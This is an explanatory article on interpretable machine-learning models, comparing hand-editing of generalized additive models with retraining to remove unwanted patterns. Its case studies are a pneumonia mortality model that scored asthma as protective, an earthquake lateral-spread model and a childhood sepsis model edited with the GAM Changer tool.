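# Unwanted patterns in interpretable machine-learning models: editing the trained model or retraining it

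## How readable models pick up unwanted patterns, and the ways to correct them

A predictive model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases to estimate something about new ones, such as whether a patient will survive, a borrower will repay, or a photograph contains a horse. Neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees often give the most accurate estimates, but nobody can follow how they calculate them. An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read. *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on predicting survival times, gives a workable test: a model is interpretable if a collection of simple plots describes it completely. Explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME do not pass this test, because they only approximate an opaque model after it has been trained. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread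 predictions*, warn that such approximations can differ from the model's logic.

An unwanted pattern is a regularity in the training data (the past cases used to fit the model) that a model should not use in its intended setting. Several models of pneumonia risk, for instance, scored asthma as lowering the risk of death. An unwanted pattern may be false, accidental or true. Someone who finds one when reading a model can edit the model by hand or retrain it, and which works better depends largely on how the pattern got into the data.

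### The generalized additive model

The standard readable model for tables of data is the generalized additive model, or GAM, which the statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in 1987. It has the form

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fk(xk)

Here y is the outcome, say 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death. The x's are the features, such as age or heart rate, and b0 is the constant intercept. Each f is a shape function, a curve or bar chart that gives one feature's contribution to the score at each value of that feature. The link function g connects the summed score to the probability. Ordinary logistic regression is the special case in which every shape function is a straight line. A GAM allows curves and jumps, but each feature still contributes separately, so a person can look up each contribution on its own graph and add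 them up.

The same predictions can come from many different splits between the terms. For example, adding 3 to the intercept and subtracting 3 from a shape function doesn't change any total. Software therefore centres each shape function so that its average over the training data is zero, and moves the difference into the intercept. A contribution above zero then raises the score relative to the average case. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) point out in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that centring also lets a person set a whole graph to zero without biasing the predictions up or down overall.

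Some effects depend on two features at once. A GAM can handle these with pair terms of the form fij(xi, xj), which a reader can inspect as heat maps. Hsiao and colleagues' earthquake model has one term for each of its five features and one for each of the ten possible pairs, so fifteen plots show the whole model.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is one way of fitting such a model. Fitting starts from a constant, the overall rate of positive cases. The computer then builds a very small decision tree on one feature to reduce the remaining errors, adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the model, recomputes the errors and moves on to the next feature. It repeats this cycle through the features, often for thousands of rounds. Because each tree uses only one feature, the computer can sum all the trees for age into one shape function for age. After the single-feature trees, it fits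 pair terms to the remaining error. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the documentation page of the main software library, describes each finished function as a lookup table whose values the model adds up.

Training on each feature in turn matters when two features carry overlapping information. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared the standard EBM with a greedy version that always builds the next tree on the most useful feature. The greedy version relies on a few strong features and leaves the curves of weaker, correlated ones nearly flat, though its accuracy is similar. A flat curve for a sensitive feature is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use it.

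### From a score to a probability

For yes-or-no outcomes the contributions add up on the scale of log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. With a baseline risk of 10%, the odds are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9, and the log odds are about −2.2. To get back from a score s to a probability p, the model computes

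p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Suppose a patient at that baseline has one feature that contributes +1. The score rises from −2.197 to −1.197, which multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, and raises the probability from 10% to about 23%. A contribution of −1 would instead lower it to about 4%. The effect in percentage points depends on where the patient starts, so the same +1 raises a patient at 50% to 73%.

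Caruana and colleagues describe a real patient scored by a model of hospital readmission within 30 days, where the baseline risk was 8.9%. The patient had been an inpatient 40 times, 19 of them in the past year. The patient's six largest contributions, four for counts of inpatient visits and two for drugs, add about 1.5 to the log-odds, which alone would raise the risk from 8.9% to roughly 30%. The model estimated 93%, so most of the rise in log-odds came from smaller terms. Caruana and colleagues say that fewer than 100 of the model's more than 4,000 terms usually matter for any one patient, but with that many terms, a person is more likely to search the model than to read all of it.

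### Where unwanted patterns come from

The sources overlap, but it helps to keep five apart.

- Treatment can change the outcome that the model predicts. Doctors gave asthmatic pneumonia patients such intensive care that fewer of them died.
- Missing or miscoded values can carry information of their own. Many medical datasets hold a 0 for a test that nobody ordered, and doctors tend not to order tests for patients who look well.
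- Labels or selection can miss the target. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, describe a sepsis model whose label records whether a child received treatment for sepsis, which is not the same as having it. A lender's records, similarly, show repayment only for people who got a loan.
- A feature can act as a proxy, meaning that it carries information about another feature because the two correlate, as a zip code can for race.
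- Two things can simply occur together in the sample. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, retell the case of an image classifier that recognised some horses by a source tag on the photographs.

The horse tag is a spurious correlation, an unwanted pattern that holds in the training data but not where people use the model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues that researchers mostly use the terms "shortcut", "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans behavior" (after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic) too informally. The asthma pattern fits the definition of a spurious correlation less well, because it was true of the patients in the records and would stay true in any hospital that kept treating asthmatics the same way.

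Often nobody can say for certain what caused an unwanted pattern. Hsiao and colleagues trained an EBM on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, to predict where the ground would spread sideways. Shallow groundwater should make spreading more likely, because more of the soil is saturated. Yet the model lowered the score wherever the water lay less than 0.7 metres down. The training set held only 21 such sites, and the ground had spread at 2 of them, about 10%, against 42% in the whole dataset. With so few sites, this could be chance. Hsiao and colleagues also suspect that a factor missing from the data, such as soil type, protected those sites, and that the model used shallow water as a substitute for it. If so, the pattern is a proxy, and it may predict correctly in that part of Christchurch but dangerously underestimate the risk in another city.

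### How an accurate pattern can do harm

A spurious correlation does obvious damage, because the model makes errors when the setting changes. The horse classifier, for example, misses horses in photographs without the tag. The harm from a true pattern is harder to notice, because the model can pass every accuracy check and still lead to worse decisions.

In an invented example, 10% of a hospital's patients die on average. Doctors treated 1,000 past patients with a chronic condition intensively, and 50 died. Without that care, 200 would have died. A model fitted to the records gives these patients a 5% risk, and the condition's contribution is about −0.75, so it appears protective. The estimate also matches further records from the same hospital, where about 5% of such patients die. The hospital then uses the model to choose whom to send home. It sends home the next 1,000 patients with the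 condition because their predicted risk is low, and 200 of them die without intensive treatment. The 5% estimate was correct for patients treated intensively, but the hospital needed to know the risk for patients sent home, and its records included no patients with the condition who had gone without intensive care.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that checking accuracy after deployment does not necessarily help either. In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre wants to cut down on palliative radiotherapy, so it reserves the treatment for patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and it correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours a worse outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients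 who would have benefited lose the treatment and die sooner, while those who gain little from it keep it. The gap between the groups widens, and with it the model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). By the usual measure the model has improved.

They prove that this can happen in a simple setting, with one two-valued feature and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one. In that setting, a rising AUC means harm if the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a good outlook, but benefit if it used to treat no one and now treats only those patients. They also show what calibration implies in this setting. A model is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the cases to which it gives a 20% risk turn out positive. If a model is calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment,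 it either changed no treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

The harms in both examples are theoretical, but the mechanism behind them applies wherever a decision based on the model changes what the model predicts. Treatment decisions based on a model can change a patient's outcome, whereas classifying a photograph of a horse doesn't change what the photograph shows.

### The corrections

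Editing means changing a trained model's terms by hand without fitting it to data again. An EBM is a set of lookup tables, so an edit replaces some of the stored values. A person can set a term to zero, flatten a dip, or make a curve rise where it used to wobble. Mitchell and colleagues contrast this with the usual loop for opaque models, in which a developer adjusts the data or the settings, retrains, and has no guarantee that the change had the desired effect. An edit leaves all other terms exactly as they were, so everyone can see what changed. For the same reason, if a correlated feature absorbed part of the unwanted pattern, that part survives the edit. The new values also depend on someone's judgement, which may be wrong.

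The line between editing and retraining is not always sharp. Hsiao and colleagues corrected their earthquake model by fitting smooth monotonic curves to the plausible parts of each shape function, then replacing the other parts with these curves. This still counts as editing because they fitted the new curves to the learned shape functions, not to the data from the 7,291 sites.

Plain retraining means fitting the model again on the same data, perhaps with different settings. There is little reason to expect this to remove an unwanted pattern, because using the pattern still reduces error on those data. A different fitting procedure may move the pattern from one curve to another, as in the comparison by Chang and colleagues, and so make it harder to find.

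One variant of plain retraining is to delete the offending column and fit the model again. This differs from setting the feature's term to zero, which leaves the other terms unchanged. Caruana and colleagues note that when someone removes a feature and retrains, the graphs of the remaining terms change wherever they correlate with the missing one. Those terms can then reproduce some of the removed term's effect, which may be the effect the developer wanted to eliminate.

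Retraining on cleaner data means correcting, reweighting or rebalancing the data, or collecting new data, to weaken the pattern, and then fitting the model again. This is the only kind of retraining that addresses the cause, but it has requirements that the other kinds lack. For example, reweighting gives more influence to cases that break the pattern, such as horses without a tag, so the data must contain some. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), a paper on making classifiers robust to spurious correlations, notes that in extreme cases whole groups are absent from the training data. There are then no such cases to reweight, and the remaining options are editing the model or collecting new data.

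New data are not always cleaner, because a model's predictions can affect the data collected later. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical unit that withholds a machine for oxygenating the blood from any patient whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Recipients of stem-cell transplants fall below that threshold, stop getting the machine and may do worse without it. If the unit later retrains the model on its newest records, those records will appear to confirm the old prediction.

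### What a test set can and cannot settle

Developers usually compare models on a test set, a random part of the data that they hold back from fitting. Random splitting guards against accidental differences between the two parts, but a pattern that runs through the whole dataset will appear in both. A model that uses the pattern therefore scores higher on the test set, and removing the pattern from the model lowers its test accuracy even if the correction is right.

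The Christchurch edits lowered accuracy by 4–5%, which Hsiao and colleagues call acceptable. This figure does not show whether the edits made the model better or worse for the next earthquake. The 21 shallow-water sites are about 0.4% of the training set, so correcting the predictions for sites like them could hardly have reduced accuracy that much. Most of the loss presumably comes from edits to parts of the curves based on far more data, where overruling the data needs a stronger justification.

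Wang and colleagues point out that accuracy over all cases barely changes when an edit changes a few values of a single feature, even if the edit matters greatly to the people affected. They treat accuracy on training and test data as "a secondary metric" and want edited models judged in their intended use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that, in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and clinical prediction, one training procedure can produce many models with equally strong test results that behave very differently in deployment. Readable models with similar accuracy can also differ. Chang and colleagues fitted GAMs of similar accuracy to the same criminal-justice data, and one showed no racial effect while another showed a strong one.

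Better evidence starts with data in which the pattern is weaker, absent or reversed, ideally data from the setting where people will use the model. In *SpurBreast*, Won et al. (2025) built such a test from breast MRI scans. They split the scans so that a feature irrelevant to the diagnosis correlated with it in the training data but not in the test data, which shows whether a model relied on that feature.

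When no second dataset exists, results by subgroup can partly substitute for one. The usual method groups examples by each combination of the suspect attribute and the true label, then reports worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 photographs, with 450 of horses with a tag, 50 of horses without one, 450 of other subjects without a tag, and 50 of other subjects with one. A classifier that uses only the tag gets 900 right, so its average accuracy is 90%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it misclassifies every untagged horse. Editing or retraining the model to raise worst-group accuracy to 80% would be a clear improvement, even if the average fell by a few points.

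Subgroup figures miss the most dangerous medical cases. In the invented hospital above, the model's risk estimates for patients with the chronic condition are correct, so breaking the results down by condition would only reassure people. The problem is that the records measure survival under intensive care, and grouping them differently cannot fix that. External validation, which means testing the model at another hospital, also misses the problem if doctors there treat such patients just as intensively.

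A model that guides treatment should be judged by patients' outcomes after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' average outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. The same design could compare an edited model with a retrained one. Monitoring outcomes in chosen subgroups before and after deployment costs less and may catch a harmful model, but outcomes may also change because of other policies or an existing trend.

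## Pneumonia deaths: a model that scored asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s a large research project, funded by the Cost-Effective HealthCare programme, studied whether computers could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Hospital treatment cost 18 to 28 times as much as treatment at home, and hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. The researchers wanted to predict each patient's probability of death, so that doctors could admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home.

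Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained and tested eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 US hospitals in the late 1980s. Of these patients, 10.86% died. Clinical experts chose 46 features from more than 250 recorded items, including age, existing illnesses, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

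### Why the neural networks never reached patients

One of the project's methods, a rule learner, produced if-then statements that doctors could read, such as one predicting death when systolic blood pressure is below 60. On one of the project's datasets, it learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors who trusted this rule would have sent home patients for whom pneumonia is especially dangerous. Caruana, who had worked on the project, described this with colleagues in 2015.

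The researchers had tried to guard against this kind of mistake. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) were concerned that patients who should be in hospital would be treated at home, so their method in *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models* let the two kinds of error carry different penalties. In the 1997 study, the penalty for wrongly predicting survival was up to 80 times the penalty for wrongly predicting death. But these penalties apply only to errors that show up in the records. If an asthmatic survived because of good hospital care, a prediction of survival counts as correct, so even a very large penalty leaves the asthma rule unchanged.

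The neural networks were the most accurate models, but they had trained on the same patients, so the researchers assumed they had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to repair it, but they worried that they could not search a network for similar patterns that nobody had thought of. Caruana and colleagues give a hypothetical example: if pregnant women with pneumonia also received intensive care, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. The researchers decided to use only readable models, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model also scored asthma as protective, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

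The harm in this case was foreseen but not observed. Doctors never used the neural networks to guide the treatment of real patients, and Caruana and colleagues do not report any patient with asthma who was sent home because of a model's prediction.

The decision also seems to have reduced accuracy by less than is usually reported. Caruana and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.86 for a neural network against 0.77 for logistic regression. Those figures come from the project's second dataset, which covered 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) describes that dataset in detail. Logistic regression scored 0.774 when trained on 1,601 patients but 0.829 when trained on only 800 of them, so something probably went wrong in the larger fit. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the cause was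 how it selected variables. The rule learner scored 0.851, not significantly worse than the best network's 0.863. On the 14,199 inpatients, the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02.

Researchers continued to develop readable models alongside the project. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) also used data from 14,199 adult inpatients, and its rule sorts patients into five classes.

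### The pattern returns in 2015

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM with pair terms to the 14,199 records, using the original split into training and test patients. The model has 56 terms, one for each of the 46 features and one for each of ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for boosted trees. It was about as accurate as the neural network that the project had withheld.

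Much of the GAM's lead over logistic regression came from how it handled numeric variables. The logistic regression model grouped them into ranges that experts had chosen, such as ages 76 to 79 and 80 to 83. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GAM the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The asthma graph again showed a contribution below zero for patients with asthma. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Researchers on the original project had not noticed these two patterns, although both were in their data.

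### Whether intensive care explains it

Caruana and colleagues state as fact that asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and that the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Wang and colleagues (2022), who include Caruana, are more cautious, writing that researchers "suspect" that asthmatics received care earlier, and that the pattern "could be" due to earlier and more intensive care.

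Cooper and colleagues' 1997 and 2005 papers give no direct evidence for this explanation and mention asthma only in their lists of variables. The 2015 model could not have been used to test it either, because the 46 features describe patients when they arrived and include nothing about intensive care.

Other explanations would fit too. All 14,199 patients were inpatients. If doctors admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia as a precaution but sent other people with equally mild pneumonia home, the asthmatics in the records would be less ill on average and would die less often, even if all inpatients received the same care. Gaps in the notes could also contribute. The database treats a condition that nobody wrote down as absent, so some asthmatics who were too ill to describe their medical history may count as patients without asthma.

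The second dataset could be used to check this, because it recorded admissions to intensive care, whether a patient had asthma, and whether the patient had been in intensive care for asthma during the past year. A first test would be to compare how often asthmatics and similar patients without asthma went to intensive care, but Cooper and colleagues do not report this comparison.

The answer affects how far to correct the model. Removing the asthma effect makes sense under all of these explanations, since none implies that asthmatics would be safer at home. Raising the asthma score above zero is justified only if asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana and colleagues say that asthmatics who stay out of hospital have a much higher risk, but they do not quantify it.

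### Setting the asthma term to zero

The simplest repair is to delete the asthma graph, which leaves the average score unchanged because the model's terms are centred. Suppose a share q of the training patients have asthma, and that the term contributes a for them and b for everyone else. Centring the term means that

q·a + (1 − q)·b = 0

If 10% of patients have asthma and a is −0.27, then b must be +0.03. These numbers are invented, because the 2015 paper shows the asthma term only as a chart. Deleting the graph raises each asthmatic's score by 0.27 and lowers everyone else's by 0.03, so the average score stays the same.

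If the model instead stored the term as −0.30 for asthmatics and 0 for everyone else, deleting the graph would raise the average score by 0.03. Even with centred terms, deleting the graph may slightly change the average probability, because the contributions add up on the log-odds scale.

If someone changes the asthma term from negative to +0.30 for patients with asthma and leaves it at +0.03 for everyone else, the average score rises by about 0.06. It would be a mistake to subtract that amount from the intercept to match the recorded death rate again. Doing so would lower the predicted risk of patients without asthma only because patients with asthma had done well in hospital.

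Two hypothetical patients, both under 50 with asthma, illustrate what these edits do. Their scores start at −2.105, the log odds of the 10.86% death rate, and their age contributes −0.25, as in the published model. The other terms, excluding asthma, add up to −0.55 for the first patient and −1.15 for the second. These sums and the asthma contributions are invented.

| Asthma contribution | First patient's score | First patient's risk | Second patient's score | Second patient's risk |
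|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 (as learned) | −3.175 | 4.0% | −3.775 | 2.2% |
| 0 (removed) | −2.905 | 5.2% | −3.505 | 2.9% |
| +0.30 (redrawn) | −2.605 | 6.9% | −3.205 | 3.9% |

Suppose the hospital admits anyone whose risk is 5% or more. In the 2005 study, a physician judged cut-offs between 1% and 5% to be clinically relevant, although he was considering severe complications as well as death. Removing the asthma term is then enough to get the first patient admitted. The second patient goes home in all three cases, and asthma would have to contribute about +0.56 for that patient to be admitted. The records cannot show whether that value is right, because they contain no asthmatics who stayed at home.

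### What the edit leaves behind

One of the 46 features is the number of diseases a patient has. It counts ten conditions, including asthma, according to the variable table in Cooper and colleagues. In the 2015 model, risk is lower for patients with a count of zero and rises slowly as the count goes from one to three. An asthmatic with no other condition has a count of one, so even after the asthma term is removed, the model gives this patient a slightly higher risk than an otherwise identical patient with a count of zero. Wang and colleagues say that asthmatics get an average risk after this edit, but the disease count makes that only roughly true.

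The count also makes the original graphs harder to interpret. It already adds some risk for each disease, so a disease's own term mainly corrects for how that disease differs from the others. A negative term may only mean that a disease is less deadly than most of the ten. This could partly explain why chronic lung disease looks protective. It is unlikely to fully explain the asthma result, because the rule learner found that asthmatics had a lower risk than the general population.

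Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with chronic lung disease or chest pain also received earlier and more aggressive care. If further investigation confirmed this, they would remove or edit both terms. Another explanation is possible for chest pain, which the 1997 variable table lists as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. Patients who report it may be more alert than those who do not, in which case removing the term would discard useful information about how ill patients are.

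The terms for wheezing and chronic lung disease can contain part of the asthma effect, even if they have other causes. Asthmatics are more likely than other patients to wheeze or to have a diagnosis of chronic lung disease, so those terms can reflect some of their good outcomes, and that part of the effect would remain after the edit. So would any pair term that combines asthma with another feature, such as age. Caruana and colleagues print five of their ten pair terms, none of which involves asthma. Anyone editing the model would need to check the other five.

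### Repairs that retrain the model

The remaining repairs retrain the model. Caruana and colleagues mention them as ways to fix a neural network, but they would work the same way for a GAM. Neither Caruana and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compare the repairs in an experiment, so the argument for each is based on how it works.

Dropping the asthma column and retraining sounds thorough, but in this dataset it may achieve nothing. If the disease count is exactly the sum of the ten conditions, then

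asthma = disease count − (sum of the other nine conditions)

A GAM can use this to rebuild the deleted term by giving the count a contribution of −0.30 per disease and each of the other nine conditions +0.30. A patient with only diabetes then gets −0.30 from the count and +0.30 from diabetes, which makes zero. A patient with diabetes and asthma gets −0.60 from the count and +0.30 from diabetes, which makes −0.30, the same as the gap between asthmatics and other patients in the invented example above. Training may not find this solution in full, but moving towards it reduces error on the training data. Anyone who drops the asthma column should therefore recalculate the count without asthma, although wheezing and chronic lung disease would still carry some information about it.

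Leaving asthmatics out of the training data works better. Their unusually good outcomes then cannot influence the model's terms for wheezing, chronic lung disease or anything else. For an asthmatic, the model estimates the risk of a patient without asthma who has the same other findings. This estimate is probably still too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The model also cannot learn that some findings, such as fast breathing, mean something different in asthmatics. And some asthmatics will remain in the training data if nobody recorded their asthma.

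The last option is to relabel every asthmatic as having died, so that the label reflects how much care they received. Caruana and colleagues point out that this confuses care with death. A model trained on these labels would assign nearly every asthmatic an extremely high risk and could no longer distinguish mild cases from severe ones. It could also overestimate the risk of other patients who wheeze, because wheezing would now often coincide with a recorded death.

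The 2005 study used a milder form of relabelling, though not to deal with asthma. Cooper and colleagues predicted "dire outcomes", which include death, severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. Of the 79 dire outcomes in their test set, 27 were intensive-care admissions without death or a severe complication. This label counts an asthmatic's respiratory failure in intensive care as a bad outcome even if the patient survived, as a model for admission decisions should. But a patient whom doctors put in intensive care only as a precaution still counts as a good outcome. If asthmatics mostly went there as a precaution, the model could still score asthma as protective.

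Two of these repairs could be combined in a readable model by retraining it without asthmatics and then setting the asthma contribution by hand. Retraining would remove traces of the unwanted pattern from the other terms, and the edit would add the extra risk from asthma, which the model could not learn from the remaining patients. Choosing the size of the edit would still require medical judgement.

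### The edits of 2022

Wang and colleagues later used an interactive tool to edit a GAM built from the data on the 14,199 patients. They had retrained the model with the InterpretML library's default settings, although they describe it as the same one, and its test AUC was 0.853. A physician and three researchers discussed the edits on a video call while one of the researchers made them.

They set the effect of having asthma to zero. They call this edit conservative, since one could argue that asthmatics should have a higher risk than average, and say further experiments should determine whether the model needs more adjustment. They give no accuracy figure for the edit.

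They also changed the age curve in two places. The predicted probability of death jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, and they feared that patients just below the jump would miss care, so they replaced the curve from 81 to 87 with a straight line. Caruana and colleagues had seen a similar jump in 2015 and thought it might be an artefact, or that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. If those patients received less care, the jump would be the reverse of the asthma pattern, because weaker treatment would have raised their predicted risk. The straight line would then spread part of this effect over younger patients without removing it.

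The other change concerned patients over 100, whom the model scored as if they were about 30 years younger. Wang and colleagues raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. They checked the edit on a sample of 5,000 training patients, where it affected 28 people and lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The tool showed that the edit had turned two correct predictions of survival into predictions of death, and that the 28 were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

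Accuracy is a poor guide to admission decisions. If an edit raised a patient's predicted risk of death from 4% to 6%, a tool using the common 50% cut-off would still predict survival, but a hospital with a 5% cut-off would now admit the patient. An edit could therefore change many admissions without changing accuracy.

The reason for correcting the model's treatment of patients over 100 also differs from the reason for correcting its treatment of asthma. The records contain very few people that old, and Caruana and colleagues thought the drop in risk probably came from overfitting. Records of more patients over 100 could show whether the drop is real, whereas records of more asthmatics from the same hospitals would only make the asthma pattern look more certain.

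### Data that could replace the judgement

Retraining on cleaner data would require outcomes for asthmatics who did not receive hospital treatment. Ideally, these would come from a trial that randomly assigned pneumonia patients to hospital or home. Cooper and colleagues considered such a trial in 1997 but judged it unethical because some severely ill patients would be sent home and do worse there. Instead, they assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. If intensive care explains the asthma pattern, this assumption fails for asthmatics.

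They also proposed randomising clinicians' access to the model, as van Amsterdam and colleagues later recommended. Cooper and colleagues cite a related controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which clinicians could see a model's mortality predictions. Hospitals used fewer resources, and patients' well-being did not suffer. Such a trial can show whether a particular model is safe to use overall, but it would need many asthmatics to detect harm to them.

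Causal methods try to estimate from existing records what would happen under a different treatment. An ordinary model estimates the risk for patients with features x under whatever mix of care they happened to receive:

P(death | x) = P(hospital | x) · P(death | x, hospital) + P(home | x) · P(death | x, home)

An admission decision requires the last factor, the risk at home. Everyone in the 14,199 records was in hospital, so P(home | x) is zero and the data contain no information about that risk. Causal software alone does not solve this problem. The 1997 study included two causal discovery methods, but used them only to choose good predictors of death.

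In 1997 Cooper and colleagues planned to use the second dataset, which included patients treated at home, to predict outcomes separately for each place of care. The best network in the 2005 paper instead predicts a single risk and uses the place of care only as an additional output during training.

The 2005 results include some data that such an analysis could use. At one cut-off, the network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of them had a dire outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how they would have done at home. The 18 patients whom doctors treated at home, although the network would have admitted them, are more informative because their outcomes occurred without hospital care. Three of them (17%) had a dire outcome, compared with 1.8% of all patients treated at home, but 18 patients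 are far too few to estimate the effect of asthma.

Estimating the risk at home from a larger dataset would require records of everything that affected both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. If doctors send people home because they look well in ways that no feature captures, home treatment will appear safer than it is. The dataset would also need enough similar patients treated at home and in hospital. If doctors admit almost every asthmatic, there are hardly any asthmatics treated at home for comparison, and someone still has to choose the asthma contribution by hand.

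## Childhood sepsis: a physician redraws the risk curves

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Doctors need to recognise it early because a child who looks only feverish can deteriorate quickly. Wang and colleagues edited a GAM for childhood sepsis with GAM Changer, the interactive tool they also used on the pneumonia model. A physician made the edits and explained most of them in terms of how the body works, but the model had learned to predict which children doctors treated.

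### How GAM Changer edits a curve

GAM Changer runs in a web browser on the user's own computer. The user loads a trained model and a sample of cases with known outcomes. The tool first shows the curve for the feature with the largest average contribution, ignoring plus and minus signs. For a numeric feature, the curve consists of flat steps, one for each bin, or range of values. The user draws a box around some of the steps and chooses an operation:

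- Interpolating replaces the selected scores with a straight line from the first to the last.
- Aligning gives every selected bin the score of the leftmost bin, the score of the rightmost bin, or the average weighted by the number of training cases.
- Deleting sets the selected scores to zero.
- The monotonicity tool makes the selected scores rise, or fall, without reversals.

The user can also drag scores up or down. After each operation the user keeps or discards the change, and at the end saves the edits to a file. The GAM Changer tutorial notebook shows how to apply this file to a copy of the trained model.

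### Forcing a curve to rise

The monotonicity tool uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest set of scores that never falls from one bin to the next. "Closest" means that the scores minimise

sum of (cases in bin) × (new score − old score)²

The computer goes through the bins from left to right. Whenever a score is lower than the one before it, the computer replaces both with their average, weighted by the number of cases. If this average is lower than the score to its left, that bin joins the group too. Here is an invented example:

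| Bin | Cases | Learned score | After isotonic regression | After interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 150 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The score falls from bin 3 to bin 4, so the computer averages them: (50 × 0.50 + 150 × 0.20) / 200 = 0.275. This is lower than the 0.35 in bin 2, so the computer merges all three bins: (100 × 0.35 + 200 × 0.275) / 300 = 0.30. The weighted sum of squared changes is 3.75. Interpolation also produces a rising curve, but its sum is about 14, mostly because it ignores the number of cases and moves bin 4, which has 150, a long way.

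Isotonic regression keeps the average score over all cases the same, so it can raise some scores only by lowering others. In the example, the 150 cases in bin 4 gain 0.10 each, and the cases in bins 2 and 3 lose the same total. Aligning bin 4 with bin 3 instead would fill the dip without lowering anyone's score, giving both bins a score of 0.50.

A developer could instead use plain retraining, with the curve constrained to rise. In InterpretML's *Monotone models*, a discussion between the library's developers and its users, the developers warn that this often fails when features are correlated. If a dataset accidentally contains two copies of a feature and the developer constrains only one, training can use the other to undo the constraint. The constrained curve then rises, but the model's overall response to the feature may still fall.

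One user replied that changing a curve after training felt "hacky" and only altered the model's output, and several others working under regulation also preferred to constrain the model during training. The developers agreed that this is better if every feature must be monotonic. InterpretML's *Version 0.6.0* (2024) added training-time constraints, but its release notes still recommend changing the curves after training. Neither the discussion nor the release notes includes an experiment comparing the two methods.

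Pair terms limit the monotonicity tool. If temperature also appears in a pair term with heart rate, a child's total score may still fall as temperature rises, even if the edited temperature curve never falls. The sepsis model was trained with the library's default of ten pair terms, and Wang and colleagues describe edits only to single-feature curves.

### What the safeguards can catch

After each edit, GAM Changer recalculates accuracy, AUC and the number of errors of each kind. The user can limit these figures to the cases in the selected part of the curve, or to one category of a feature, such as women. Users can then easily notice an accidental edit that ruins the model or an edit that causes many more errors in one group. But the tool counts errors against the recorded outcomes, so it has the same limits as any test set, and it doesn't measure calibration.

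The choice of sample cases affects these figures too. The tutorial notebook recommends validation cases if the user has them, and otherwise a large part of the training set. The physician used 5,000 randomly chosen training cases. The model was fitted to those cases, so its accidental bumps will tend to look more useful on them than on new patients.

A second panel shows which other features distinguish the affected cases. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) explain in *GAM Changer*, a paper on the prototype, that users need another way to notice correlations because they can see and edit only one curve at a time. The tool compares how the affected cases and all training cases are distributed across each feature's bins, and lists the features with the largest differences first. In a model of house prices, for example, the panel shows that changing the scores of high-quality houses would mostly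 affect newer houses.

This ranking can hide rare characteristics. The tool squares the differences in the bin shares, adds them up and takes the square root. If a word appears in the notes of 2% of all children but 6% of the affected ones, the result is about 0.06. If the shares are 40% and 50%, it is about 0.14. The rare word ranks lower even though it is three times as common among the affected children as among all children. With few affected cases, large differences can also arise by chance. The panel also cannot show characteristics missing from the data. The sepsis model's features do not include sex or ethnicity, so an edit that mostly affected girls would go unnoticed.

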